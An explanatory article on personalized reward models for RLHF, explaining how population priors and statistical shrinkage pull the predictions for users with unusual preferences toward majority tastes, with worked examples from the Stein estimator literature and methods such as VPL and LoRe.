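# Population priors in personalized reward models and the pull toward majority preferences

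## How reward models are personalized, and why they borrow from other users

A reward model scores each possible chatbot response by how much people would prefer it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a reward model learns from their choices, and developers then train a language model to produce responses that score well. Developers usually train one reward model on everyone's comparisons, so every user gets the same scores. A personalized reward model gives scores that also depend on which user is asking. It predicts a person's preferences from a handful of that person's own choices and fills the gaps with patterns from other people's choices. Those patterns fit some people better than others, so a person with unusual tastes may get predictions closer to the majority's preferences than to their own.

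### One pair of responses, two users

The raw material is the preference pair. A person sees a prompt and two responses, A and B, and picks one. The prompt might be a question about how mortgages work, with A a full page of detail and B three sentences. To turn picks into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that ties the probability of a choice to a difference in scores:

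P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score, and the sigmoid is the function 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which turns any difference d into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 for A gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose Ana picks the detailed answer, A, nine times in ten, and Ben picks the short one, B, nine times in ten. A reward function fitted to Ana alone would score A about 2.2 higher than B, and one fitted to Ben alone would score B about 2.2 higher than A. A single reward function for both users has only one score difference for this pair of answers, so it can't match both. With equal amounts of data from each, the best fit is a difference of zero, which predicts that both users pick at random. With three people like Ana for every Ben, A gets 70%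 of the pooled picks, and the best fit scores A about 0.85 higher, which is too small a lead for Ana and has the wrong sign for Ben.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same split between detailed and concise answers to motivate its method. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) considers how satisfied users are when a system cannot tell them apart. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, the system can always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49% unhappy every time, or mix the answers in proportion, which leaves everyone unhappy about half of the time. The paper also shows that choosing the answer after learning who the user is never lowers expected satisfaction. For an equal mix of Anas and Bens, it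 raises the hit rate from 50% to 90%.

Anonymous comparisons don't record which choices were Ana's and which were Ben's. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context: anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The main case is the rater's identity, but the term also covers differences in raters' instructions, as when one group looks for helpful answers and another for harmless ones. Their example is a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. The company asks whether users want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, and most say they would rather see something else. Everyone answers honestly, but training then makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and badly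 hurts the students who need it. They prove that standard training settles such conflicts in the same way as the Borda count, a known voting rule.

A personalized reward model moves one piece of hidden context, the user's identity, into the input. The score becomes r(x, y, u), for a prompt x, a response y and a user u, and the formula now applies to each user separately:

P(u prefers A to B) = sigmoid(r(x, A, u) − r(x, B, u))

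Ana can have a reward difference of +2.2 and Ben one of −2.2 without contradiction. This requires little extra data collection because, as Barreto and colleagues point out, each comparison needs only a non-identifying label for the rater.

### Why each user cannot have their own model

The direct way to build r(x, y, u) is to train a separate reward model for each user on that user's choices alone. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), an analysis of personalization methods, states that this would in theory personalize best if each user supplied enough data. In practice, each user supplies very little data.

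PRISM, one of the main datasets of real raters, gives a sense of how little data there is per person. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to hold live conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered a participant's opening message, the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the conversation continued with the highest-rated model. The task took 70 minutes on average, probably longer than most people would ever spend deliberately giving a chatbot feedback. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, used data from 1,029 of these people and kept 15,754 pairs of answers out of training to test the model. The median user had 15 of these test pairs, with a range of 8 to 32, so even testing whether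 a model has learned one person's preferences typically relies on about 15 choices.

Fifteen choices are weak evidence of what a user prefers. A user with no view on length would still pick the shorter answer in at least ten of fifteen pairs about 15% of the time. Responses also differ in tone, politics, formatting and caution. Eldagla's team built on a model that represents each response by 4,096 numbers, so even the simplest individual reward function would have 4,096 weights to estimate. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) argue in *PersonalLLM* that, in practice, a provider can neither gather enough data from every user nor store a separate copy of the model, or even a small add-on to it, for each one.

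There is also a good reason that datasets tend to contain few choices from each person. Barreto and his co-authors derive a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error across the whole population. The bound goes to zero as the number of raters grows, even if each makes only one choice, but with a fixed number of raters it eventually stops shrinking, however many choices each makes. So for a fixed number of comparisons, the bound favors having as many raters as possible, each making as few choices as possible. This is a sound way to learn about a population, but it yields almost no information about any one person.

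### Borrowing from people who agree

The solution, collaborative filtering, comes from recommender systems. It predicts what a person will like from records of other people's choices, assuming that people who agreed before will probably agree again. This doesn't require a theory of why they agree. If Ana and Carla made the same choice on eight of the nine pairs they both saw, and Carla has also judged a tenth, then Carla's choice on the tenth is a reasonable guess at Ana's.

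In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) apply this to reward models. Users' rewards can be laid out in a table with a row for each user and a column for each response, nearly all of it empty. They assume that each row is a mixture of a few basic rows. These form a shared basis, a small set of reward functions common to all users, and each user has a short list of weights for mixing them. One basic function might favor detail and another brevity, with Ana weighting them nine to one and Ben one to nine. The system learns the basis once, from all users, and freezes it, so it only has to estimate the weights for a new user. With a basis of eight functions, a size that Eldagla's team often uses, that means eight numbers per user instead of 4,096.

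Other methods borrow from existing users in different ways. In *CoPL* (2025), a graph links users to responses, and a new user's representation comes from existing users with similar preferences. Poddar's team trains an encoder that turns a few of a user's choices into a compact description, and the reward depends on that description. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports that five samples from a new user are enough to beat a standard reward model.

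Such numbers are possible only because of what the shared part has already learned from thousands of other users' comparisons, as one of Barreto's experiments shows fairly clearly. The researchers tested several models on 500 new simulated users, with ten choices from each. Their own model, whose shared features came from training that distinguished between raters, predicted about 70% of choices correctly. A second model used features learned from the same comparisons without rater labels, and refitting its last layer to each user worked no better than not adapting at all. Some more flexible models also did poorly, probably because ten examples are too few to estimate that many parameters.

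### What borrowing means for a person with unusual tastes

A population prior is a model's initial estimate of a user's preferences, based on data from other users. Predictions for a new user come entirely from this prior. As the user makes choices, the predictions move toward what those choices suggest, but a few choices move them only part of the way. Statisticians use the term shrinkage for pulling an individual's estimate away from that person's own data and toward a common value, often the population mean. The amount of shrinkage is calculated from how much people actually differ and how noisy one person's record is.

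Shrinkage makes preference estimates more accurate on average across users. If most people like detail, the user who picked the shorter answer ten times in fifteen probably did so partly by luck, and shrinkage corrects for this by moving the estimate somewhat toward the population mean. But for an atypical user, whose true preferences lie far from that mean, the same correction replaces a fairly accurate estimate with a worse one. Fifteen choices are too few to tell whether a user is atypical or just made an unusual run of picks.

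Being atypical in this sense is different from belonging to a minority group. A member of a small religious community may want the same travel advice as most other users, and someone from a country's demographic majority may dislike the bullet points that most users prefer.

A prior learned from everyone is itself a combination of everyone's preferences, so personalization may not avoid combining conflicting preferences. While Ben's record is short, his scores come mostly from that prior, and his conflict with Ana may simply have moved from the final score to the starting guess. This casts doubt on two claimed benefits of personalization. Bose and colleagues describe collaborative ranking as a method that need not aggregate conflicting opinions into a single reward function, and Poddar and colleagues present theirs as a way to serve under-represented groups whom a standard reward model would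 ignore.

In principle, Ben's own choices can still outweigh the majority's preferences, because a personalized model updates its starting guess about him as he makes more choices, which a single reward function for all users can't do. Whether they do in practice depends on how many choices he would have to make, and on whether any mixture of the shared reward functions describes his preferences.

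### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers can use statistical theory to calculate exactly how much an atypical user loses, once they have specified how preferences vary and how noisy choices are. They need data to learn how widely real people's preferences vary, and studies in this field repeatedly use three datasets.

| Dataset | Who or what supplies the choices | Size | Median comparisons per person |
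|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 English-speaking participants | 27,172 comparisons | 19 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid annotators in five countries | 233,319 comparisons | 67 |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated users, each a mix of ten reward models | 10,402 prompts with eight responses each | As many as the researcher generates |

(A comparison can involve up to four responses, so counts of comparisons and counts of pairs differ.)

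In PersonalLLM, ten existing reward models score every response, and each simulated user is a random weighting of those scores. One setting controls how much the users differ. In the populations that Zollo and colleagues examine, the most popular response wins a majority of users on only about half of the prompts. When they instead told a reward model to judge as various described personas, that figure was close to 90%. Simulation has the advantage that the researcher knows each user's true preferences and can measure the loss to an atypical user directly. But the researcher also decides how much the users disagree, and Zollo and colleagues explicitly do not claim to depict human behavior with high fidelity. An experiment of this kind can therefore show that a method would fail a minority with certain tastes, but not whether such a minority exists.

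Real raters make genuine choices, but nobody can look up their true preferences, so the only check is whether a model predicts choices it has not yet seen. Disagreement alone is weak evidence that raters have different stable tastes. Kirk and colleagues calculate that in PRISM's US sample, even the most widely preferred model would win only 45% of the time against three randomly drawn rivals, but some of that spread may come from topic or passing mood. PRISM's participants also wrote their own prompts, so two of them seldom judged the same responses. The Community Alignment dataset, from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, so researchers can see where people disagree about identical material.

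The responses shown to raters also limit which preferences they can express. Zhang's team used ordinary sampling to draw sets of four responses to everyday prompts from 21 language models, and on average only 15% of the sets contained a response that leaned toward traditional or religious values. A person who preferred such a response could not have chosen one from the other sets. Asking a model to write four different responses raised the share to 60%, and Community Alignment uses this technique. A weak individual signal in PRISM could therefore be due as much to the responses on offer as to the people who rated them.

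Eldagla and colleagues split each user's reward into a population part and a personal part. On both the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets, the personal part did not reliably improve predictions of held-out choices. The same method did recover individual preferences that the researchers had planted in artificial data and in PRISM. They warn that the datasets could still contain individual preferences that are weaker or take another form. If they don't, shrinkage harms atypical users less than the simulations suggest.

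The remaining kinds of evidence are less direct. In privacy experiments, researchers add random noise during training to protect individuals, then measure whose predictions get worse. This can show whether the model loses rare preferences first when the individual signal weakens, though added noise may not have the same effect as a short user record. Studies of feedback loops track how a system's outputs influence the choices that later train it, which a fixed dataset can't capture. When these studies use simulation, their results depend on the rule the researcher chose for how tastes respond. Developers' documents can describe how a company wants its model to treat a user it knows nothing about, but they don't measure what an unusual user actually receives.

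## The statistics of shrinkage and who it harms

The loss to an atypical user is easiest to calculate when a preference is a single number, such as the difference in score between a detailed answer and a short one. Ana's true value is +2.2 and Ben's is −2.2. A system has only an estimate of each value, x, computed from that user's own choices. The estimate misses the true value by a random amount with variance v, and v gets smaller as the user makes more choices. True values also vary between users, with variance T, around the shrinkage target m, which in this section is the population mean (a developer could choose some other target). The shrunken estimate combines x and m:

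estimate = w·x + (1 − w)·m, where w = T/(T + v)

The data weight w is the share of the estimate that comes from the user's own data. If users differ a great deal and their records are long, w is close to 1 and the target m hardly matters. The individual signal in data from real raters is weak, so T, which measures how much users differ, could be close to zero. In that case w is also close to zero, and m serves nearly everyone well.

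The formula for w comes from minimizing the sum of two errors. Noise in the user's own record contributes w²v to the expected squared error, and the pull toward the target contributes (1 − w)²d², where d is the distance between the user's true value and m. Since d² averages T across the population, the average error is w²v + (1 − w)²T, which is smallest when w = T/(T + v). *The Future of Indirect Evidence* (Efron, 2010) gives the reduction in total squared error, compared with using each person's own average, as a fraction 1 − w, which is half when T equals v.

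Now suppose that nine users in ten are like Ana and one is like Ben. The population mean is 1.76 and T is about 1.74. With v = 2, the data weight is 0.47. Ana's expected squared error falls from 2 to about 0.5, while Ben's rises from 2 to about 4.9. The average over all users drops from 2 to 0.93, so the system looks much better when judged by average error. Ben's estimate averages −0.08, which predicts that he picks the detailed answer 48% of the time, when he actually picks it 10% of the time.

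### Stein's guarantee covers only the total

The calculation above takes m and T as known. In 1955 the statistician Charles Stein proved a more surprising result that requires no assumption about how the true values are spread. It applies to three or more unknown means, each measured with the same amount of normally distributed noise. Moving all the measurements toward a fixed point, by an amount calculated from the data, gives a lower total expected squared error than leaving them alone, whatever the true means are. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson add in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox* that at least four means are needed if the target is the average of the measurements.

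*Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (Morris and Lysy, 2012) applies shrinkage to an index of how well heart bypass patients fared at ten New York hospitals. The state average is 0 and the noise variance is 1. The James-Stein estimator, the best-known version of Stein's method, moves each mean toward the target by a fraction (k − 2)/S of the distance between them, where k is the number of means and S is the sum of their squared distances from the target in units of noise variance. Here S is 11.62, so every hospital's estimate moves 69% of the way to the state average, and the best one drops from 2.05 to 0.64. The estimated total error falls from 10 to about 4.5.

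The drop in expected error from 1 to 0.45 is an average across hospitals. Some hospitals may have a larger expected error than before, as long as the others' gains outweigh their losses. Morris and Lysy explain that no method can guarantee an improvement for every hospital, because no method of estimating a single mean beats the plain average at every possible true value. Rao and Shinozaki (1978), in *Precision of individual estimators in simultaneous estimation of parameters*, had already calculated errors for the individual estimates and warned that the improvement in the average may not carry over to them.

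Stein's theorem doesn't require the quantities to be related. Vassend and colleagues retell an example in which the share of foreign cars in Chicago is added to a set of baseball players' batting averages, and shrinking the whole mixture still lowers the expected total error. So a lower total is no evidence that the other users resemble Ben. Resemblance does affect the size of the gain, which is large when the true values lie close together and slight when they lie far apart. The choice of target matters too. Perlman and Chaudhuri's *Reversing the Stein Effect* (2012) shows that shrinking toward a point picked from the data, without reliable knowledge of the true values, will probably increase the error.

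The total also counts everyone's squared error equally. Morris and Lysy doubt that hospital administrators would accept equal weighting, since errors about a children's hospital or a remote one may matter more than others. If the weights are unequal enough, the James-Stein estimator no longer beats the plain averages. Equal weighting would also ignore the greater harm a wrong guess does to the low-income students in the Pell Grant example.

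Chatbot users also have records of different lengths, so v differs between them. Morris and Lysy point out that if the noise is very unequal, keeping Stein's guarantee for every possible set of true means requires moving the noisiest averages least, when they should move most. Practical methods therefore assume some distribution of true values across the population and give each user a separate w, with the shortest records moving furthest. The guarantee then applies to a user drawn at random from that population, not to a particular user with given preferences, such as Ben.

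### Which users lose

Without shrinkage, a user's expected squared error is v. With shrinkage it is w²v + (1 − w)²d². Shrinkage therefore harms the user when the bias it adds exceeds the noise it removes:

(1 − w)²d² > (1 − w²)v

Dividing both sides by (1 − w)² leaves v(1 + w)/(1 − w) on the right, and putting in w = T/(T + v) reduces this to

d² > 2T + v

*Multivariate limited translation hierarchical Bayes estimators* (Ghosh, Papageorgiou and Forrester, 2009) derives an exact formula for the error of one shrunken estimate. For a single trait in a large population, shrinkage changes a user's expected squared error by (1 − w)²(d² − 2T − v), where w is the weight on the user's own data, d is the user's distance from the population mean, T is the variance of the trait across users, and v is the noise variance of the user's unshrunken estimate. Shrinkage therefore harms users for whom d² exceeds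 2T + v, and the harm depends on how far they lie beyond that threshold and how strongly their estimates are pulled toward the mean.

If true preferences follow a normal distribution, the share of users beyond the threshold depends only on the ratio of v to T. The table lists this share for four noise levels, along with the expected squared error, in units of T, for users two and three standard deviations from the mean.

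| Noise v | Data weight w | Users harmed | Error at 2 SD, own data → shrunken | Error at 3 SD, own data → shrunken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4T | 0.20 | 1.4% | 4.00 → 2.72 | 4.00 → 5.92 |
| T | 0.50 | 8.3% | 1.00 → 1.25 | 1.00 → 2.50 |
| T/4 | 0.80 | 13.4% | 0.25 → 0.32 | 0.25 → 0.52 |
| T/10 | 0.91 | 14.7% | 0.10 → 0.12 | 0.10 → 0.16 |

When records are very noisy, shrinkage harms only the few users with extreme preferences, because a user's own average is so unreliable that even a distant target is a safer guess. As the noise variance v falls, users' own averages become more reliable, and the share of users harmed by shrinkage rises toward 16%.

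The share of users harmed levels off because the pull weakens as v falls. For small v, shrinkage removes noise of about 2v²/T and adds bias of about v²d²/T². The v² cancels when the two are compared, so shrinkage harms a user when d² exceeds 2T, which is true of about 16% of a normal population. Both amounts also approach zero as v does, so each harmed user loses less and less. In the table, the user at three standard deviations is worst off, relative to using their own data alone, in the middle rows, where the record is already fairly informative and the pull is still strong.

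A developer can't tell from users' records which of them shrinkage harms. If preferences are normally distributed, shrinkage lowers the average error even among users whose records show the same extreme preference, because most of them are less extreme than their records suggest, but it harms the few whose records are accurate.

The 16% ceiling is specific to the normal distribution. With nine Anas to one Ben, shrinkage harms every Ben, or 10% of users. With three Anas to one Ben, it harms every Ben when v is below T, which is 3.63, so a quarter of users are worse off, though only mildly. A prior that represented two separate groups could do better than a single mean. For any distribution, shrinkage with the correct m and T harms fewer than half of users, because d² averages T and so fewer than half can have a d² above 2T.

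Real systems describe a user with several numbers, such as the eight weights of a shared basis. If we sum Ghosh and colleagues' formula over eight independent traits, each with v = T, only about 0.2% of users lose overall, but about half lose on at least one trait. A person whose taste is unusual only in length might therefore get better predictions about tone and caution but worse ones about length. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much length matters to them.

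### The 1970 batters

The classic test of shrinkage uses baseball, where early predictions can be checked against later results. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, took 18 major league players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season. From those 45 attempts they predicted each player's batting average, the share of attempts that produce a hit, for the rest of the season. They included Roberto Clemente, whom they knew from other years to be an exceptional hitter, because they expected an extreme player to be a hard case for the method.

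Efron and Morris transformed the averages to a scale on which v is 1 for every player, and estimated T at 0.26. This made w 0.21, so each player's prediction moved 79% of the way toward the group average, which was .265 on the original scale. The total squared prediction error was 17.56 for the players' own early averages and 5.01 for the shrunken predictions, which were closer for 15 of the 18 players. On the original scale, the totals are about 0.075 and 0.022, based on the mean errors that *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) reports for the same data.

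Clemente was one of the other three. He had hit .400, the method predicted .290, and he hit .346 over the rest of the season. Pericchi and Perez call that prediction very poor, and it was, but it was 56 thousandths too low, while his early average was 54 thousandths too high. He was a very good hitter who had had a lucky start. If his later average stands in for his true ability, his squared distance from the mean on the transformed scale was 1.48, just inside the threshold of 2T + v = 1.53. So the most famous case of harm from shrinkage was a borderline one, in which shrinkage barely changed the size of the error.

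The other two players who did worse under shrinkage, Ron Swoboda and Ellie Rodriguez, were slightly below-average hitters whose early averages happened to be accurate. Shrinkage was a good bet for players like them, but it made their predictions less accurate in this one season. Thurman Munson had the opposite luck. He started at .178 and hit .316 afterwards, so the prediction of .244 was far closer than his early average, even though he was really one of the best hitters in the group.

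Efron uses "Clemente problem" for the general worry that a low total error can hide poor results on genuinely unusual cases. He writes that Clemente was learning "too much from the experience of others" because the calculation placed him among less talented players. How much this matters depends on what the estimate is for. In his *Rejoinder* (2010) to comments on the paper, Efron imagines "the Clemente of drugs" and suggests that pulling it toward the average might seem less desirable.

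### Capping the pull

Efron and Morris proposed a remedy, limited translation estimators, in 1971 and developed it further in 1972. These estimators shrink each person's estimate as usual, but never move it more than a fixed distance from that person's own average. People near the mean get the full benefit of shrinkage, and nobody's estimate ends up far from their own data.

In the baseball example, full shrinkage would have moved Clemente's prediction by 1.56 standard deviations of the noise. Capping the move at 0.68 standard deviations gave a prediction of .351, close to the .346 he achieved. The cap kept 80% of the expected reduction in total error and lowered the worst expected error for any single player from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of the plain average.

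The actual results were mixed. A looser cap, which kept 90% of the expected reduction in error, gave Clemente .334 and lowered the total error to about 4.5, better than full shrinkage. The tighter cap raised it to about 5.8. Munson's prediction was worse under both caps because his terrible start was mostly bad luck and the caps kept his prediction close to it. The tighter cap gave him .218 instead of .244. His error was the largest under every method, and it grew from 1.08 to 1.49 on the transformed scale. A cap limits the expected error for a person with unusual true ability, but it also leaves more of the error caused by an unusual run of luck.

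Ghosh and colleagues extend the method to people described by several numbers. They show that the average error under a cap is a weighted mix of the average errors with and without shrinkage, so a developer can decide in advance how much of the reduction in average error to give up. In their example with three numbers per person, they give up 10% of it. The error of an uncapped estimate keeps growing with the square of the person's distance from the mean, while the capped error levels off. Their cap depends on a person's overall distance from the mean, so a user with one unusual taste and many ordinary ones may never reach it.

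### Priors that allow for exceptions

Another approach is to change the assumption that makes the pull so strong on exceptional people. The formula for w assumes a normal prior, which gives very little probability to values far from its center. Pericchi and Perez explain why widening that prior with a larger T doesn't solve the problem. Under any normal prior, everyone with the same amount of data moves the same proportion of the way to the mean, and a larger T only lowers that proportion for everyone, including the ordinary players who benefit from the pull.

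Predicting Clemente's .346 from his .400 requires a data weight of about 0.6, which means a prior variance almost six times the one Efron and Morris estimated. Applying that weight to all 18 batters would raise the total squared error, measured in ordinary batting averages, from about 0.022 to 0.035, and would lower Munson's prediction to .213.

A heavy-tailed prior gives more probability to values far from the center than a normal prior does, so the proportion by which it pulls an average toward the mean can differ between people. Pericchi and Perez try two such priors, with quartiles matched to the normal prior's so that the middle half of the population covers the same range under all three. With a double-exponential prior, the pull grows with distance from the mean and then levels off, which closely reproduces limited translation. With a Cauchy prior, whose tails are heavier still, the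 pull grows and then fades, so an average far enough from the mean barely moves. Near the mean, both priors pull somewhat harder than the normal one.

| Player | First 45 at-bats | Full shrinkage | Limited translation (tighter cap) | Cauchy prior | Remainder of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .351 | .314 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .329 | .301 | .298 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .287 | .282 | .222 |
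| Munson | .178 | .244 | .218 | .238 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .194 | .226 | .200 |

The Cauchy prior improved the predictions for Clemente, Robinson and Alvis, whose early averages were on the correct side of the group mean. It made those for Johnstone and Munson slightly worse, because their extreme starts were mostly noise. Over all 18 players, the Cauchy prior's mean squared error was 5% lower than the normal prior's. Pericchi and Perez also fitted fuller models that also estimate the population's center and spread, and two of these, with Cauchy priors, lowered the error by about 7%.

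Pericchi and Perez conclude that heavy tails both reduce the total error and ease the Clemente problem, with only a little more computation. The evidence that heavy tails do both is thin. The model with the lowest total error predicted .291 for Clemente, practically the same as ordinary shrinkage, so its advantage must have come from other players. The normal priors scored slightly better on two standard criteria for comparing models, though the differences were much smaller than their own uncertainty. Pericchi and Perez take this as a failing of the criteria, since the 80% prediction intervals of their Cauchy models covered Clemente's final average and those of the normal models didn't. But 18 players may simply be too few to show how heavy the tails of batting talent are.

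Heavy tails work best when records are long enough to separate talent from luck. Polson and Scott (2010), in *Good, great, or lucky?*, used heavy-tailed priors to screen 53,038 publicly traded companies in 93 countries for sustained high returns on assets, with data going back 45 years. Even then, they found that demonstrably superior performance was quite rare after accounting for chance and the number of companies compared. A heavy-tailed prior allows for exceptional companies, but the data must still show that a given company is exceptional.

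A user with fifteen choices provides much less evidence, and it may be unreliable. The Cauchy prior barely shrinks an extreme record because the model assumes normal noise of known size, which makes a very large error nearly impossible. If a user clicks carelessly, or two people share an account, large errors are possible, and the model will treat them as an unusual taste. Ordinary shrinkage would correct much of that mistake.

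Choices between pairs create another difficulty that batting averages don't. Suppose a user picks the short answer fifteen times out of fifteen. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score difference of 10 explains that record about as well as a difference of 100, so the data put no upper limit on the strength of the preference. A normal prior supplies that limit. The tails of a Cauchy prior fall so slowly that the average over plausible values is infinite. A developer would need lighter tails or a cap to get a usable estimate, and either would bring back some of the pull toward majority preferences.

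## Where the population prior sits in current methods

The prior is explicit in the shrinkage formula, as a target m and a variance T, but rarely in personalized reward models. These models may store what they learn from other users in a penalty term, a fixed set of reward functions, a list of similar people, or parameters that all users share. The location matters to an atypical user because some of these arrangements stop pulling the user's estimated preferences toward the majority once the user has made enough choices, and others never do.

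### VPL: a penalty on distance from a common center

Variational Preference Learning (VPL), the method from Poddar and colleagues, summarizes a user's choices in a latent vector z. A neural network called the encoder maps the choices to a normal distribution for z, with a mean μ and a variance σ² in each coordinate, and the system draws z from that distribution. A second network, the decoder, computes the reward r(x, y, z) from the prompt x, the response y and z.

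Both networks learn together. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the quantity that training maximizes as an average over users of

E[log P(chosen preferred to rejected | x, z)] − β · KL(q(z | D) ‖ N(0, I))

Here D is the user's set of choices and q(z | D) is the distribution that the encoder outputs for it. The first term is higher when the rewards fit the user's choices. The second term subtracts a penalty, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q is from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. β sets the penalty's weight.

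That standard normal distribution is VPL's population prior. For one coordinate, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). With σ² at 1, the penalty grows with the square of the mean's distance from the center, from 0.5 at a mean of 1 to 4.5 at a mean of 3. Ben gets a z far from the center only if it improves the fit to his choices by more than it increases the penalty.

This is exactly shrinkage in a simplified case where z is a single number, the user's true preference, and the user's record gives an estimate of z with normal noise of variance v. The best μ is then w times that estimate, with w = 1/(1 + βv). At β = 1, this is the earlier formula for w with T = 1 and m = 0. A larger β has the same effect on w as a noisier record.

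In a standard Bayesian calculation, the fit term is a sum over the user's choices, so it outgrows the penalty as choices accumulate. Kim and Kim write it as an average, which doesn't grow with the number of choices. Taken literally, their formula gives fit and penalty the same relative weight at 500 choices as at five, unless the developer lowers β for longer records. In their main tests β was between 0.0000003 and 0.00003, so the penalty's direct pull should have been slight.

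### Posterior collapse and the swap test

Kim and Kim found that VPL is prone to posterior collapse, in which the encoder outputs nearly the same distribution, the prior, for every user. They suggest two causes. First, choices are noisy and long texts are hard to compress, so z is an unstable signal and the decoder learns to ignore it. Second, the decoder also receives the full prompt and response, which is enough to fit the choices fairly well without information about the user. Once the rewards no longer depend on z, any departure from the prior increases the penalty without improving the fit, so any β above zero, however small, pushes μ to 0 and σ² to 1 for every user.

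Collapse sets the data weight w to 0 for every user, regardless of how long their records are or how much users differ. Ordinary shrinkage would do this only if there were no real differences between users.

Kim and Kim tested this on simulated users. In their hardest dataset, each user chooses by one of four criteria (helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness), as scored by GPT-4, and the encoder gets at most eight choices per user. They counted active units, the coordinates of z whose mean varies noticeably across the test data. VPL had none on this dataset, at any of three values of β and with either of two underlying language models. Tests in *CoPL* suggest the same thing. On data from two equally large groups of simulated users, VPL predicted 73% of choices correctly where the groups agreed and did no better than chance (50%) where they disagreed.

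The swap test can reveal a collapse even when users' types are unknown. The encoder processes Ana's record twice, once unchanged and once with the chosen and rejected responses swapped in every pair. The swapped record describes a fictitious user with opposite tastes, so the two outputs should differ. Kim and Kim found that in a working encoder the mean changed sign and the variance stayed the same, while in a collapsed encoder neither changed.

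The proposed remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), builds this mirror pattern into training. A guidance loss rewards the encoder for giving the real and the reversed user opposite means and matching variances. SPL then passes z through transformations that can turn the normal distribution into a more complicated one. The part of the encoder's output that flips under a swap controls the shifts, and the rest controls the scaling. Finally, the decoder lets z alter the scores a lot when z carries a clear signal, and keeps them close to those of the shared model when z is uncertain. This is also a pull toward the population, and it depends on how informative the user's record is.

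| Simulated users | Language model | One reward for all | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types | 3 billion parameters | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| Two types | 8 billion parameters | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Four types | 3 billion parameters | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| Four types | 8 billion parameters | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

An accuracy of 62% may be close to the best that models of this size can do. *CoPL* trained a separate reward model for each group, with every user's group known, and these models reached about 62% on a similar dataset with the same four types.

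With two types and the larger language model, 91% of VPL's units were active, but its predictions were no better than those of a single reward shared by all users. A latent vector can vary between users without helping to predict their choices, so the absence of collapse is weak evidence that a model personalizes.

It is also unclear which part of SPL is responsible for its gains. With four types and the larger model, adding only the guidance loss did not stop VPL from collapsing, while the other two components alone reached 62.1% accuracy. But with the smaller model, removing the guidance loss lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%. When users supplied only two to four choices each, SPL's lead over a single reward for all users shrank from 4.5 percentage points to 1.2.

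Methods that prevent collapse still keep a prior with a single center. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) replaces that prior with a mixture of normal distributions, one for each of several learned preference styles, so the penalty no longer pulls everyone toward the middle of the whole population. On a very diverse population of PersonalLLM users, the model predicted 95.3% of choices correctly, compared with 91.7% with the standard normal prior and 93.3% with no penalty, so pulling everyone toward one center was worse than not pulling. On two datasets from real raters, the mixture beat both alternatives by one to two points, and neither alternative was consistently better than the other.

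### LoRe: mixtures of a fixed basis

LoRe has no such penalty. It picks the weights on its frozen basis functions that best fit the new user's choices. Bose and colleagues require only that the weights be non-negative and sum to one.

Nothing in this fit refers to an average user, so a small record can have a large effect. After a single choice, the best fit puts all of the weight on whichever basis function favors the chosen response by the widest margin. (If the developer starts from equal weights and stops the fitting early, the estimate moves less.)

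The population enters through the basis functions. With two, every possible user is a point on the line segment between them. With three, the functions are the corners of a triangle, and every user lies inside it or on its edge. Adding more functions gives a shape with more corners, but users still can't lie outside it.

For any pair of responses, a user's score difference is a weighted average of the basis functions' differences, so it always lies within their range. Suppose the basis comes from people who mostly like detail, and its three functions score the detailed answer above the short one by 3, 1.5 and 0.5. The lowest difference any mixture can give is 0.5, so the model would predict that Ben picks the detailed answer at least 62% of the time, when his actual rate is 10%. Training on another thousand of his choices would put all of his weight on the third function, but the prediction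 would still be 62%.

Some users outside the shape lose much less than this. Suppose one axis measures a liking for detail, the other measures a liking for warmth, and the three basis functions are at (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). A user at (2, 2) wants both qualities, but the weights sum to one, so more of one quality means less of the other, and the closest mixture is (1, 1). That mixture still ranks every pair in the right order and only understates how sure the user is. A user at (−2, 2), who wants warm answers with little detail, does worse. The closest mixture is (0, 2), which gets warmth right but gives detail no weight.

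Negative weights would widen the range of preferences the model can express. A negative weight on a function that rewards detail expresses a liking for brevity, so Ben would not need a function of his own. But if every basis function scores a response the same with or without bullet points, no set of weights can express a dislike of them. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* also builds each user's reward as a linear combination of base reward functions, so it has at least this limit. The model from Lee and colleagues is more limited, since its weights are always positive and sum to one.

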